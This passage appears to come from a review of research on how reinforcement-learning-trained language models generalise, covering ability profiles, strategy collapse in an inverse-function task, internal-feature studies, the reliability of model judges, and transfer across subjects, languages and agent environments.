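To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers group the items by their level on that scale and leave out any item with a higher rating on another. For each level, they calculate the share of items that the model solves. They then fit the curve used in item response theory, with an added steepness s:

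chance of success at level l = 1 / (1 + e^(s(l − a)))

Here a is the ability, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. On 3,785 natural science items, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and an accuracy of 62%. Its accuracy would drop below 40% if the test contained many more copies of the level 5 items, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same. The levels also don't depend on which other models took the test, unlike the difficulties in item response theory.

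We can compare a model's profile of 18 abilities with an item's demands. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we would expect the model to fail because its ability on the second scale is below the demand.

For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the demand ratings and an estimate of how hard each item is to guess. The table gives the AUC averaged over 15 models. Here, the AUC is the chance that a solved item gets a higher predicted success rate than a failed one.

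| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings did about as well as a fine-tuned language model on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones, where word embeddings became useless. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about what makes items hard, but less direct evidence for the ability profiles, because the classifier learned from the ratings, not the fitted abilities. Predictions got worse on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. The AUC fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1 and from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. The researchers think the test had too few items hard enough to challenge the reasoning models.

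That shortage also affects the ability scores. To make each curve come down, the researchers assume that success reaches zero at level 20, and they give this assumption half the weight in the fit. An ability score above 5 is therefore partly an extrapolation.

Reasoning models scored higher in logical and quantitative reasoning, in identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, in understanding other people's beliefs and intentions, although only about 300 items tested that understanding. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. This pattern would fit the idea that reasoning training improves how models use knowledge more than how much they know. But four of the six reasoning models had learned by SFT from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the other two, o1 and o1-mini, have no published starting models to compare them with.

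Comparing profiles of the same model before and after RL would be a better test. It would also take fairly little compute, since a subset of 6,179 items gives nearly the same results as the full set. But the format problem would remain. The two oldest models in the study, which had no instruction tuning, often repeated the prompt instead of answering it, and the method scores that as a lack of ability on whichever scale the item tests.

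## Identifying the strategy behind an answer

On easy problems, a model that guesses and checks can score as well as one that works the answer out, but guessing stops working when there are too many possibilities to try. OMEGA measured how far accuracy fell on harder problems, but mostly did not show whether the model was still using the same method. SPARKLE gave the model a plan. Another approach is to record which method a model chooses on its own and check whether it keeps that method on unfamiliar problems.

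In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) designed a task to identify the strategy behind a model's answers. Their RL-trained model solved familiar problems by a sound method but often switched away from it on harder ones. Adding a different kind of training problem largely prevented the switch. The switch seems real, but it explains less of the lost accuracy than the paper suggests.

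### Finding the inputs of a function

Each problem contains the Python code of a function f that turns one string of digits into another. The model gets an output y and has to find k different inputs x for which f(x) = y.

In one problem, the first digit of the function's output is the sum of the first and last digits of x, modulo 5. The remaining output digits are the middle digits of x, each modulo 5. The task is to find three inputs that give 424331344.

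Working backwards is easy here. The middle digits can stay as they are in the output, and the first and last digits can be 4 and 0. So 4243313440, the output with a 0 on the end, is a solution. Adding 5 to the second digit gives another, 4743313440. A model could instead guess ten-digit strings and run each one through the function, but only about one string in two million works.

Pang and Wang use "derivation" for working backwards and "enumeration" for guessing whole strings. They had another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, label each answer. An answer counts as derivation if most of the digits come from equations, even if the model being tested tries several values for the rest.

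The score for a problem is

accuracy = min(c, k) / max(k, m)

where c is the number of different correct inputs and m is the number submitted. Suppose the model submits the two solutions above, along with 4243313441 and 4243313442, which are wrong. Then c = 2, k = 3 and m = 4, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Without the two wrong inputs it would be 2/3. The formula therefore penalises a model for padding its answer with guesses.

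Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO on 18 functions that can give the same output for several inputs. The training problems had outputs of 4 to 6 digits and asked for two inputs. The in-distribution test kept these settings but used six new functions. Of the four harder tests, one asked for 3 to 6 inputs, one had outputs of 6 to 10 digits, and one combined both changes. The fourth, Length Change, used functions whose outputs are longer or shorter than their inputs, as in the example.

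### From derivation to guessing

After training, the model scored about 91% on the in-distribution test and used derivation in 85% of its answers. When it had to find more inputs, its accuracy stayed above 80%. On the other three tests, derivation fell below 50%, and accuracy on Length Change was 6%. In most failures, the model kept trying digits until it ran out of tokens. Pang and Wang call this reasoning-strategy collapse. They point out that the starting model was evidently capable enough to learn the task, and that the trained model was not exploiting a flaw in the reward.

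They then trained a second model on an equal mixture of the original problems and problems with exactly one solution. One of the added functions reverses the digits and adds 1 to each, with 9 becoming 0. To find the input that produces 5203, the model has to subtract 1 from each digit and reverse the result, which gives 2914. The second model did about as well as the first in-distribution but much better on Length Change. The table gives the means of three training runs.

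| Length Change | Original problems only | With one-solution problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5.3% | 21.7% |
| Answers using derivation | 48.3% | 93.3% |

The differences are large compared with the variation between runs, and the pattern also appeared with another set of functions. Adding more functions with several solutions did not help, so more varied training data alone does not explain the improvement.

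The mixture restored derivation almost completely, but the second model still failed most Length Change problems. The table also suggests that the choice of strategy was not the main difficulty. Even if all of the first model's successes came from derivation, its derivations averaged only 11% (5.3/48.3). At that rate, using derivation 93.3% of the time would raise accuracy to about 10%. The rest of the rise to 21.7% probably came from the second model carrying out its derivations better. It could also be that the first model guessed on the problems that were easier to derive, but this seems unlikely.

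The labels may also exaggerate the change of strategy. The judge had a third label for answers that get stuck in repetition, and was told to use it even if the answer began with a valid derivation. Pang and Wang merged this group with enumeration, so an answer that starts as a derivation and then gets stuck is counted as enumeration. Part of the fall in derivation may therefore come from failed derivations instead of a change of strategy. Reporting the stuck answers separately would show how large this part is.

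Results from other training mixtures also show that choosing the right strategy is not enough to get the right answer. When three quarters of the training problems had one solution, the model used derivation most often, but the model trained on the equal mixture was more accurate. On 128 problems where the models disagreed, the model with the most one-solution training made execution errors on 32.8%, compared with 24.2% for the equal-mixture model. In one case it set up the right equations for a six-digit output, worked through the first few, wrote that it would solve the others similarly, and then gave two wrong answers.

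Pang and Wang also tested the two models on six mathematics benchmarks, where the first averaged 35.9% and the second 39.8%. One AIME 2025 problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97, which means that b + 7 must divide 9b + 7. The second model rewrote 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. This gives b = 21 and b = 49, and the correct answer of 70. The first model checked only the divisors of 7 and missed 21. The example fits the idea that the second model preserves more of a problem's structure, but the averages are weak evidence for it because the largest differences are three problems out of 30 on AIME 2025 and three out of 40 on AMC 2023.

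All of the main results come from one starting model. Pang and Wang considered Llama-3.1-8B too weak for the study because it reached only 27.1% in-distribution after RL, and Qwen3-4B too strong because it reached 97.8% after 20 training steps. Excluding them was reasonable for finding an example of strategy collapse, but it leaves open how common the problem is. It would be especially useful to know whether Qwen3-4B also starts guessing on Length Change.

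### Information gained per step

Pang and Wang explain the results by how much each step narrows the search. Identifying a solution requires

D = log₂(number of candidates / number of solutions)

bits of information. In the example, one string in 5⁹ works, so D is about 20.9 bits. Each of the nine output digits gives an equation that rules out four fifths of the remaining candidates, which is worth log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Rejecting one wrong ten-digit guess provides almost no information. Derivation can therefore cope with a much larger search within the same number of tokens.

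Pang and Wang connect this to RL through p, the model's chance of success. A token that raises p from 30% to 50% contributes 0.2. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but they prove that, averaged over many samples, it reinforces tokens in proportion to their contributions. Rewarding only the final answer can therefore also reinforce good intermediate steps.

The proof assumes that answers are simply right or wrong, that each group of samples is large, and that GRPO does not clip its updates. The experiment gave partial credit and used groups of 16, so the result is an approximation. More importantly, the proof doesn't show that training favours derivation in particular. The contributions within any correct answer add up to 1 minus the starting chance of success, so a lucky guess has the same total as a derivation, and derivation gains an advantage only by succeeding more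 often.

This suggests a simpler explanation, that guessing rarely works on problems with one solution, so RL reinforces it less. Pang and Wang tested their theory by shortening the maximum answer from about 8,000 to 5,000 tokens and, separately, by adding restrictions on the digits. Both changes increased derivation, as the theory predicts, but they also make guessing less successful. The experiments therefore support the advice to train on problems where guessing fails, but they don't show that bits per token is the right measure.

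### Strategies in causal reasoning

A model's strategy can also change during training. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models a network of ten yes-or-no variables, with the probability of each variable given those that directly influence it. Association questions ask how likely a variable is to have a given value after another has been observed. Intervention questions ask how likely that is if someone sets another variable to a chosen value. Counterfactual questions ask how likely it would have been under a different setting, given what actually happened. Answers had to be within 0.01 of the correct probability.

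Most questions require summing over the variables they don't mention. In a chain of ten variables where each influences only the next, a brute-force solution for the last variable adds up 512 products, one for each combination of the other nine. An incremental solution finds the probability of the second variable, then the third, and so on, and needs only 18 products. Both are correct, but the brute-force sum has many more chances for a mistake.

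Lu and colleagues trained 3B, 7B and 32B Qwen2.5-Instruct models and had OpenAI's o4-mini label the strategy and the reasoning errors in 80 answers per question type. After RL, the 7B and 32B models used the incremental method more often and made fewer errors such as treating an intervention as an observation. The 3B model, by contrast, tried to do the calculation before RL but rarely got it right, and afterwards it usually stated an answer without calculating. From its accuracy alone, a reader could tell that RL had not worked well, but not that the model had stopped trying to reason.

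RLVR beat SFT for the two larger models on association and intervention questions, and when the test used a different question type from training. It did worse than SFT for the 3B model, and for every size when the training and test questions were both counterfactual. But the SFT models answered directly, while the RL models wrote out their reasoning. On association and intervention questions, a 32B model prompted to reason beat the 32B SFT model even without further training. Much of RL's lead may therefore come from writing out the reasoning. The comparison of strategies before and after RL avoids this problem.

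Lu and colleagues conclude that RLVR helps only when the model already has some ability at the task. Three model sizes are limited evidence for a threshold, but the conclusion fits the fact that GRPO requires successful samples. It also fits the results on counterfactual questions. A standard way to solve these questions is to build a second copy of the network for the hypothetical world. The researchers saw no model attempt this before or after RL, and a hint describing the method made little difference to accuracy.

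### Comparing features inside the models

Two models could write similar solutions while processing the problem differently. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared the internal activations of models trained with RL and SFT on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They used a sparse crosscoder, a network that learns to describe the activations of several models as combinations of shared "features", only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they calculated

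specificity = strength in trained model / (strength in starting model + strength in trained model)

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means the feature is almost unique to the trained model.

Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT produced many more features near 0 or 1, and its most distinctive features appeared early and stayed. RL changed fewer features, and the most distinctive ones kept changing during training. Shi and colleagues conclude that RL largely preserves the starting model's representations, which could explain why it also preserves abilities outside mathematics.

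The SFT and RL models differed in learning rate as well as training method. The rate for SFT was 50 times that for RL, which could by itself cause larger internal changes. The crosscoder can also mislabel features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the common L1 penalty, which Shi and colleagues' formula also uses, can make shared features look unique to the trained model. Some of the features attributed to SFT may therefore have existed before that training.

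Shi and colleagues then looked for features that cause generalisation. They took questions that the RL model answered correctly and the starting model got wrong, and kept the features that were more active in the RL model on all five non-mathematical benchmarks. This left 50 features in one model and 16 in the other. Switching these features off made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of these questions. Strengthening them in the starting models led those models to answer 13% to 56% of the questions correctly.

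These figures are hard to interpret because of how the questions were selected. The RL model started at 100% and the starting model at 0%, so any disturbance could only lower the first score and raise the second. Most of the questions had four options, so a starting model that began answering at random would get about 25% right. On two further benchmarks, the intervention fixed 23% and 24% of four-option questions and 28% and 33% of two-option questions, which is no better than guessing. Some other gains, such as 56% on science questions, are well above chance. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features would be a much better baseline, and testing on all questions would also be much better.

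Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, put arithmetic errors into solutions and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to detect them. Across 13 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, while the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They conclude that RLVR makes the model use its best reasoning more often but does not change that reasoning. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, the first checkpoint already had 200 steps of RL, and the probe tested only how the model represents three kinds of arithmetic error.

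Internal evidence of this kind can supplement test scores by showing where training changed a model and suggesting interventions to test. Researchers currently need behavioural tests to establish whether a change matters.

Pang and Wang also used a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would derive or guess the answer. This worked at the start of the first model's reasoning, but only later in the second's. Pang and Wang suggest that the first model picks a strategy before considering the problem, but by then it has already read the whole prompt, including the code. Also, the second model guessed so rarely that the probe had few guesses to learn from. A stronger test would be to change the activations and check whether the strategy changes, as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) did for final answers.

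### The accuracy of the judge

Strategy labels depend on the model that assigns them. Pang and Wang labelled 100 answers by hand and agreed with their judge on 96. Errors at that rate can't explain a 45-point difference in the use of derivation, unless they are concentrated in the Length Change answers. In the causal-reasoning study, the first author agreed with o4-mini on 37 of 40 strategy labels but only 25 of 30 error labels. With so few examples, the true agreement on error labels could be between about 66% and 93%.

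High agreement doesn't help if the definition is unstable. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into a model's reasoning and had the model continue. A judge then classified the continuations that still reached the right answer as silently ignoring the error or openly correcting it. The share classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four sets of judge instructions. Whether the error led to a wrong final answer was a much more stable label, and two human annotators agreed on it in all 500 cases they checked.

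Pang and Wang's distinction between calculated and guessed digits is more concrete than the one between ignoring and correcting, but mixed answers still require judgement. Relabelling the same answers with a few different instructions would be an easy way to check how much the results depend on the wording.

### Written reasoning and actual computation

A label can correctly describe what the model wrote but not how it reached its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier questions, a probe could often read a model's final answer from its activations long before the written reasoning revealed it. On harder questions, the answer emerged more gradually.

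Jia and Mu's experiment shows a similar effect of difficulty. For Gemma-2-9B, an inserted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge, and 40.9% on the difficult BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Jia and Mu conclude that written steps have little influence on easy problems and more on hard ones. But recovering from an error doesn't prove that the written steps were unnecessary, since a model that uses its reasoning might also detect the mistake and redo the calculation.

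It is also hard to tell from the text which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 continuations from each point in a solution and measured how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one solution, two steps began with text suggesting that the model might have made an error. The first left the chance unchanged, while the second raised it from 52% to 94%. Language models that read the text were poor at identifying the steps that mattered, especially in correct solutions, even after training for the task.

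These results weaken claims about individual steps more than they weaken Pang and Wang's labels. A model is unlikely to find several ten-digit solutions without using its written work, and a model that fills thousands of tokens with guesses is certainly using its token budget to guess. But the label can't show whether guessing caused the failure or the model started guessing because it couldn't derive the answer. One could test this by giving the guessing model the opening lines of the other model's derivation and letting it continue. If its accuracy rose to the other model's level, the choice of strategy would be the main problem.

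The reasoning may also become harder to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that RLVR on new kinds of task makes the language of a model's reasoning drift in unpredictable directions. A judge that works well on the starting model could therefore be less accurate on the trained one.

### Strategies outside synthetic tasks

Pang and Wang chose string functions because these functions allow only a few recognisable strategies. Ordinary problems allow many more, and a single solution often combines several.

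People can agree fairly well on whether two solutions use the same strategy. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), two annotators compared 600 pairs of solutions to MATH-500 problems, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An automatic method based on embeddings also matched human labels well. When it grouped two solutions together, it was right 88% of the time, and it found 84% of the pairs that belonged together.

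The number of strategies depends on how finely one divides them. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), which groups solutions in mathematics, physics and medicine, tells its judge to separate solutions only if their overall strategies are completely different. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) also has its judge separate solutions based on different interpretations of the problem. For example, one could count the divisors of 360 by testing every number up to 360, or by testing only up to 18 and pairing each divisor with its partner. Under the first rule, a judge would probably treat both as trial division, while under the second it might separate them because pairing uses an extra idea.

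Grouping solutions also doesn't show which strategy will keep working on harder problems. In the string task, researchers can calculate in advance that guessing will fail as outputs get longer. For ordinary problems, they would have to find out whether each strategy keeps working, for instance by prompting a model to use it and measuring accuracy as difficulty increases.

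## Transfer to other subjects and to unseen environments

A developer who trains a model on mathematics may hope that it will also get better at reading contracts or using a website. These tasks share no template or solution method with the training problems, so researchers can't test for this transfer by altering those problems. Instead, they train a model in one subject or environment and test it in several others.

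The results form a matrix. Each row is a model trained on one subject or in one environment, and each column is a test run on all the models. Each entry is the model's gain on that test over its starting model.

An entry in the matrix is a held-in gain if the model was trained and tested on the same subject or environment, and a held-out gain otherwise. Researchers could also fill the matrix with scores for a model's conduct, but most have measured only task success.

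Held-out scores have generally risen much less than held-in scores, and some have fallen. But several of the published averages depend on one or two large entries, and some of the largest changes probably come more from the form of the answers or the test setup than from reasoning.

### Mathematics, programming and knowledge

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared each of 18 published models with its starting model on 16 benchmarks. All 18 had publicly documented RL training data. The benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes law, finance, medicine and checking statements against tables. The researchers then trained their own models, each on only one of these three domains.

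The published models gained an average of 2.87 points on the domains in their training data and lost an average of 3.19 points on other domains. Neither average describes a typical model. Eight of the 18 models got worse even on the domains they had trained on. On other domains, three models lost between 23 and 28 points, while the remaining 15 gained an average of 1.3 points. A small decline on other domains still seems to be usual, since 12 of the 18 models lost accuracy there and the median change was a loss of about 2.5 points.

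Some of the changes are too erratic to be changes in reasoning ability. For example, three sizes of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder were trained by the same method, but on other domains the 3B version gained 2.6 points, the 7B version lost 23.3 and the 14B version gained 24.3.

The form of the answers may explain part of this. Hu and colleagues report that Fino1-8B, a model trained on financial questions, scored 3.26% on the medical benchmark PubMedQA before that training and 1.28% after it. PubMedQA's possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so random guessing would score about 33%. A starting model that scores 3% is probably giving answers that the grader can't read, so a further fall isn't evidence about its medical reasoning.

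The published models also differ in their algorithms, data and settings, a problem the controlled experiments avoid. Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO on 40,000 problems from each domain in turn. For mathematics, they repeated the experiment with another algorithm and another starting model. The table gives the gains in percentage points after training on mathematics.

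| Starting model | Algorithm | Mathematics | Other two domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | +3.13 | −1.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO | +3.96 | −1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | +6.47 | +1.41 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that changing the configuration consistently fails to improve generalisation. The difference between the two columns is indeed about 5 points in every row. But the Llama model's improvement on the other domains was statistically significant.

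The figure for the other two domains also combines different results. Training on mathematics improved programming scores, but training on either mathematics or programming lowered scores on the knowledge-intensive tests. The published models trained on mathematics, programming or both show a similar pattern. They gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on programming, but their scores on the knowledge-intensive tests hardly changed (−0.27).

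Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, while legal and financial questions require interpretation. This explanation fits these results but is harder to reconcile with the model they trained on knowledge-intensive questions, which improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge-intensive tests. They suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning, but this doesn't explain why the model failed to improve at unstructured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that law, medicine and finance are too different from each other to count as one domain, which would make many of the "in-domain" tests out-of-distribution.

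*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* also combines a survey with controlled training. It tests more than 20 published reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, planning as an agent, programming and ordinary instruction-following. Most of the models that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to the other areas. In both surveys, a high mathematics score was a poor guide to a model's other abilities.

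Only the second study compares RL with SFT in controlled experiments, because Hu and colleagues trained no SFT models. When the training data was only mathematics, RL transferred better than SFT. The study attributes the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just generated, and reports the same benefit from supervised on-policy training. SFT on other models' answers changed the model's internal representations and output much more than RL did.

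Shenfeld and colleagues gave the same explanation for why models lose less of their old abilities under RL. It also fits the Generalization Spectrum experiment, where a model trained on its own correct answers came close to RL on distant problems. The two transfer studies are compatible, since RL on mathematics can disturb a model's other abilities less than SFT does and still add very little to them.

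### Training in one language and testing in another

A change of language leaves the mathematics of a problem intact, so transfer should be easier. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on translated mathematics problems in one language at a time and tested it on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in ten languages. The starting model averaged 31.8%. Training in English raised the average to 45.2% with SFT and 62.7% with RL, while RL in German raised it to 71.5%. German also beat English in a repeat of the experiment with another model, SmolLM3-3B.

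RL on English problems raised the model's score on Bengali problems from 1.2% to 47.5%. English problems can't have taught the model Bengali, so it must already have been able to interpret the questions and failed for some other reason, such as not giving its answer in the required form. On Swahili, in which the model is presumably weaker, the score rose only from 7.3% to 9.5%.

Huang and colleagues also report that the benefits of RL extend to science questions in other languages, but the evidence is weak. The RL-trained models averaged 26% to 27% on a translated version of GPQA Diamond, a test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. The starting model scored 20.6%, so RL may only have taught it to always pick an option.

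### Agents in five environments

An agent takes a series of actions and sees the result of each before choosing the next. A new environment can change the knowledge it needs, the form of its observations and the commands it can use. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five text-based environments. The agent buys products from a simulated online shop in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts items as in Minecraft in TextCraft, does household tasks in ALFWorld, and moves around a grid in BabyAI.

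The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with GRPO and tested every agent eight times per task. They first tested transfer within an environment, dividing the tasks into easy and hard according to the 7B model's success before training. The table gives the 7B model's percentage scores on the hard tasks. The last column shows the gain from training on easy tasks divided by the gain from training on hard ones.

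| Hard tasks in | Starting model | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60.1 points, and the gain in ALFWorld was larger. In three of the five environments, training on easy tasks helped almost as much as training on hard ones.

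Much of what an agent learns in these environments is probably how to operate them, which is the same for easy and hard tasks. In SearchQA, by contrast, each question needs different facts, and training on easy tasks accounted for a smaller share of the gain. The trained agents also worked more efficiently. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model needed an average of 4.2 turns, down from 10.8.

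Knowing how to operate one environment helps much less in another. The next table shows the full matrix for the 7B model, with the starting model's scores in the first row and gains in percentage points below. Held-in gains are in parentheses.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 | – |
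| WebShop | (+57.91) | +2.09 | +7.12 | −2.43 | +12.21 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.48 | (+14.93) | +1.62 | −9.81 | +13.33 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +9.71 | +1.00 | (+47.25) | +4.94 | +10.95 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +5.72 | −1.60 | +2.50 | (+65.44) | +5.91 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | −18.34 | −1.78 | +5.62 | +1.57 | (+21.79) | −3.23 |

The held-in gains average 41.5 points and the held-out gains 3.4. For the 3B model, the averages are 50.7 and 3.3.

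The BabyAI row shows how much a held-out average can hide. Its value is

(−18.34 − 1.78 + 5.62 + 1.57) / 4 = −3.23

which looks like a slight decline everywhere. In fact, the agent did slightly better in TextCraft and ALFWorld and slightly worse in SearchQA, while its WebShop score collapsed from 28.59 to 10.25. Someone who planned to use this agent for shopping would have lost almost two thirds of its ability.

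The positive averages also depend on a single column, BabyAI, where every agent improved. Tests there account for more than 60% of the total held-out gain, and the other 16 held-out entries show an average gain of only 1.7 points. The step size in TextCraft's scores implies about 100 test tasks, so a gain of two or three points there could easily be due to chance.

Xi and colleagues think the BabyAI agent failed in WebShop because BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the agent came to depend on the list and could not choose valid actions without it. An agent trained in TextCraft and then in BabyAI scored 23.0 in WebShop, compared with 38.3 after TextCraft alone, so the damage appeared in more than one training run. But the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same BabyAI training. The 7B agent also did not collapse in the other environments, although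 none of them lists the actions either. Training an agent in a version of BabyAI without the list would test this explanation directly.

The largest held-out gain, 18.48 points on WebShop after the 7B model was trained in SearchQA, is easier to explain because both environments involve searching. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained agent pasted its entire instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.09 points, possibly because better searches don't help much when the agent can't work out the answer from what it finds.

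Some environments are also harder to transfer to. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so an agent that has learned other commands gets no hint about what to change. Both search-based agents did worse on ALFWorld than the starting model.

Poor transfer matters less if developers can also train the agent in the new environment. Xi and colleagues tried this for all 20 ordered pairs of environments and found little forgetting. For example, an agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained only there, and its WebShop score hardly changed (from 86.50 to 86.32). This helps developers who know where they will use an agent, but it doesn't help with environments they can't anticipate.

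### Which training environments transfer best

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, asked what kind of environment to train an agent in when its eventual use is unknown. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. They trained an agent in each environment and tested it in the other three, repeating every run with three random seeds.

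Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could solve almost no tasks in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had almost no performance to lose there. They therefore prepared two starting models, one with a short period of RL on WebShop and the other with SFT on example runs from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the results for the SFT version, with gains and changes in percentage points.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Average steps | Held-in gain | Average held-out change |
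|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All 12 of Liu and colleagues' held-out scores fell, whereas 15 of the 20 in Xi and colleagues' 7B matrix rose. The starting models may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' model had just learned three of the four environments through SFT and could forget those skills. Xi and colleagues used a general-purpose model that still had a lot of room to improve on agent tasks.

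Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between environments to two properties. The first is the amount of information in each state, which they measure by the average number of characters the agent has to read. The second is planning complexity, which they measure by the average number of steps in an attempt. Sokoban and SciWorld are high on both, while ALFWorld has short states and WebShop needs few steps. On this view, an agent that has to find the relevant details in a long description and plan many steps ahead should learn habits that are useful elsewhere.

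Realism did not predict transfer. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, and their tasks and text are similar. Yet the agent trained in ALFWorld scored 10.0% in SciWorld, while the one trained in Sokoban, an abstract grid of coordinates, scored 13.0%. Liu and colleagues argue that transfer depends on the processing an environment requires of the agent, and that ALFWorld's compact states require little reading. Training in a similar environment could also hurt transfer by leading the agent to reuse commands that no longer work, but they did not test this.

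The measure of planning complexity mostly reflects how often the starting model fails, because attempts stop after 50 steps and a failed attempt counts as 50 however short the best solution is. The starting model solved 14.1% of Sokoban tasks and 21.9% of ALFWorld tasks. At those rates, failures alone would contribute about 43 steps to Sokoban's average of 44 and 39 to ALFWorld's average of 42, and successful attempts would average about 7 steps in Sokoban and 13 in ALFWorld. Hard environments may therefore transfer better whether or not they need long plans.

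The losses in other environments might instead depend on how much the agent learned in training, since ALFWorld produced both the largest held-in gain and the largest losses elsewhere, and the environment with the smallest gain produced the smallest losses. Liu and colleagues checked this by training an agent longer in Sokoban, until its held-in gain reached 68.4 points. It still did better in other environments than the agent trained in ALFWorld. This answers much of the objection, although longer training did worsen the relative standing of both Sokoban and SciWorld. With only four environments, many properties could correlate with the results by chance, and the researchers call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

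They went on to change one of the properties directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the states, for example that a wall is painted blue or that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page. The task, the commands and the rewards stayed the same. They measured the effect as

change = (sum of held-out scores with added text − sum without) / sum without

For the SFT version, an agent trained in WebShop had held-out scores of 17.0, 9.0 and 13.8 without the added text and 25.8, 11.8 and 15.5 with it. The total rose by 33%, from 39.8 to 53.1. The improvement was 7% for agents trained in ALFWorld and 6% for those trained in Sokoban. For the other starting model, the published scores give improvements of 20%, 22% and 30%, but the improvements listed in the paper are 33% to 43%.

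This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of four environments because only one thing changed. The held-out totals improved in all six comparisons, and the held-in gains barely shrank. But the added text mostly reduced a drop in held-out performance, and eight of the SFT version's nine held-out scores were still below the starting model's. The benefit might also come from variety rather than the amount of information, since the irrelevant text differed between attempts. Adding the same long passage every time would separate these explanations.

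Preparation before RL also affected what the two starting models forgot. RL in Sokoban reduced the first model's WebShop score by 56% but the SFT version's by only 11%. The protection did not extend to Sokoban, which the SFT data had left out. After RL in WebShop, the first model's Sokoban score rose by 2%, while the SFT version's fell by 36%. Another team using the same environments but a different starting model could therefore get quite different entries in its matrix.

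### The test setup as part of the environment

In these studies, the unfamiliar environment was a shop, a house or a puzzle. The software that connects a model to a test, often called a harness, can also be unfamiliar. It determines what the model sees and what it can remember between actions, and it can change a score by more than most of the training effects described above.

ARC-AGI-3, made by ARC Prize, tests behaviour in unseen environments using a set of simple games that are meant to be new to every player. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who completed the same level.

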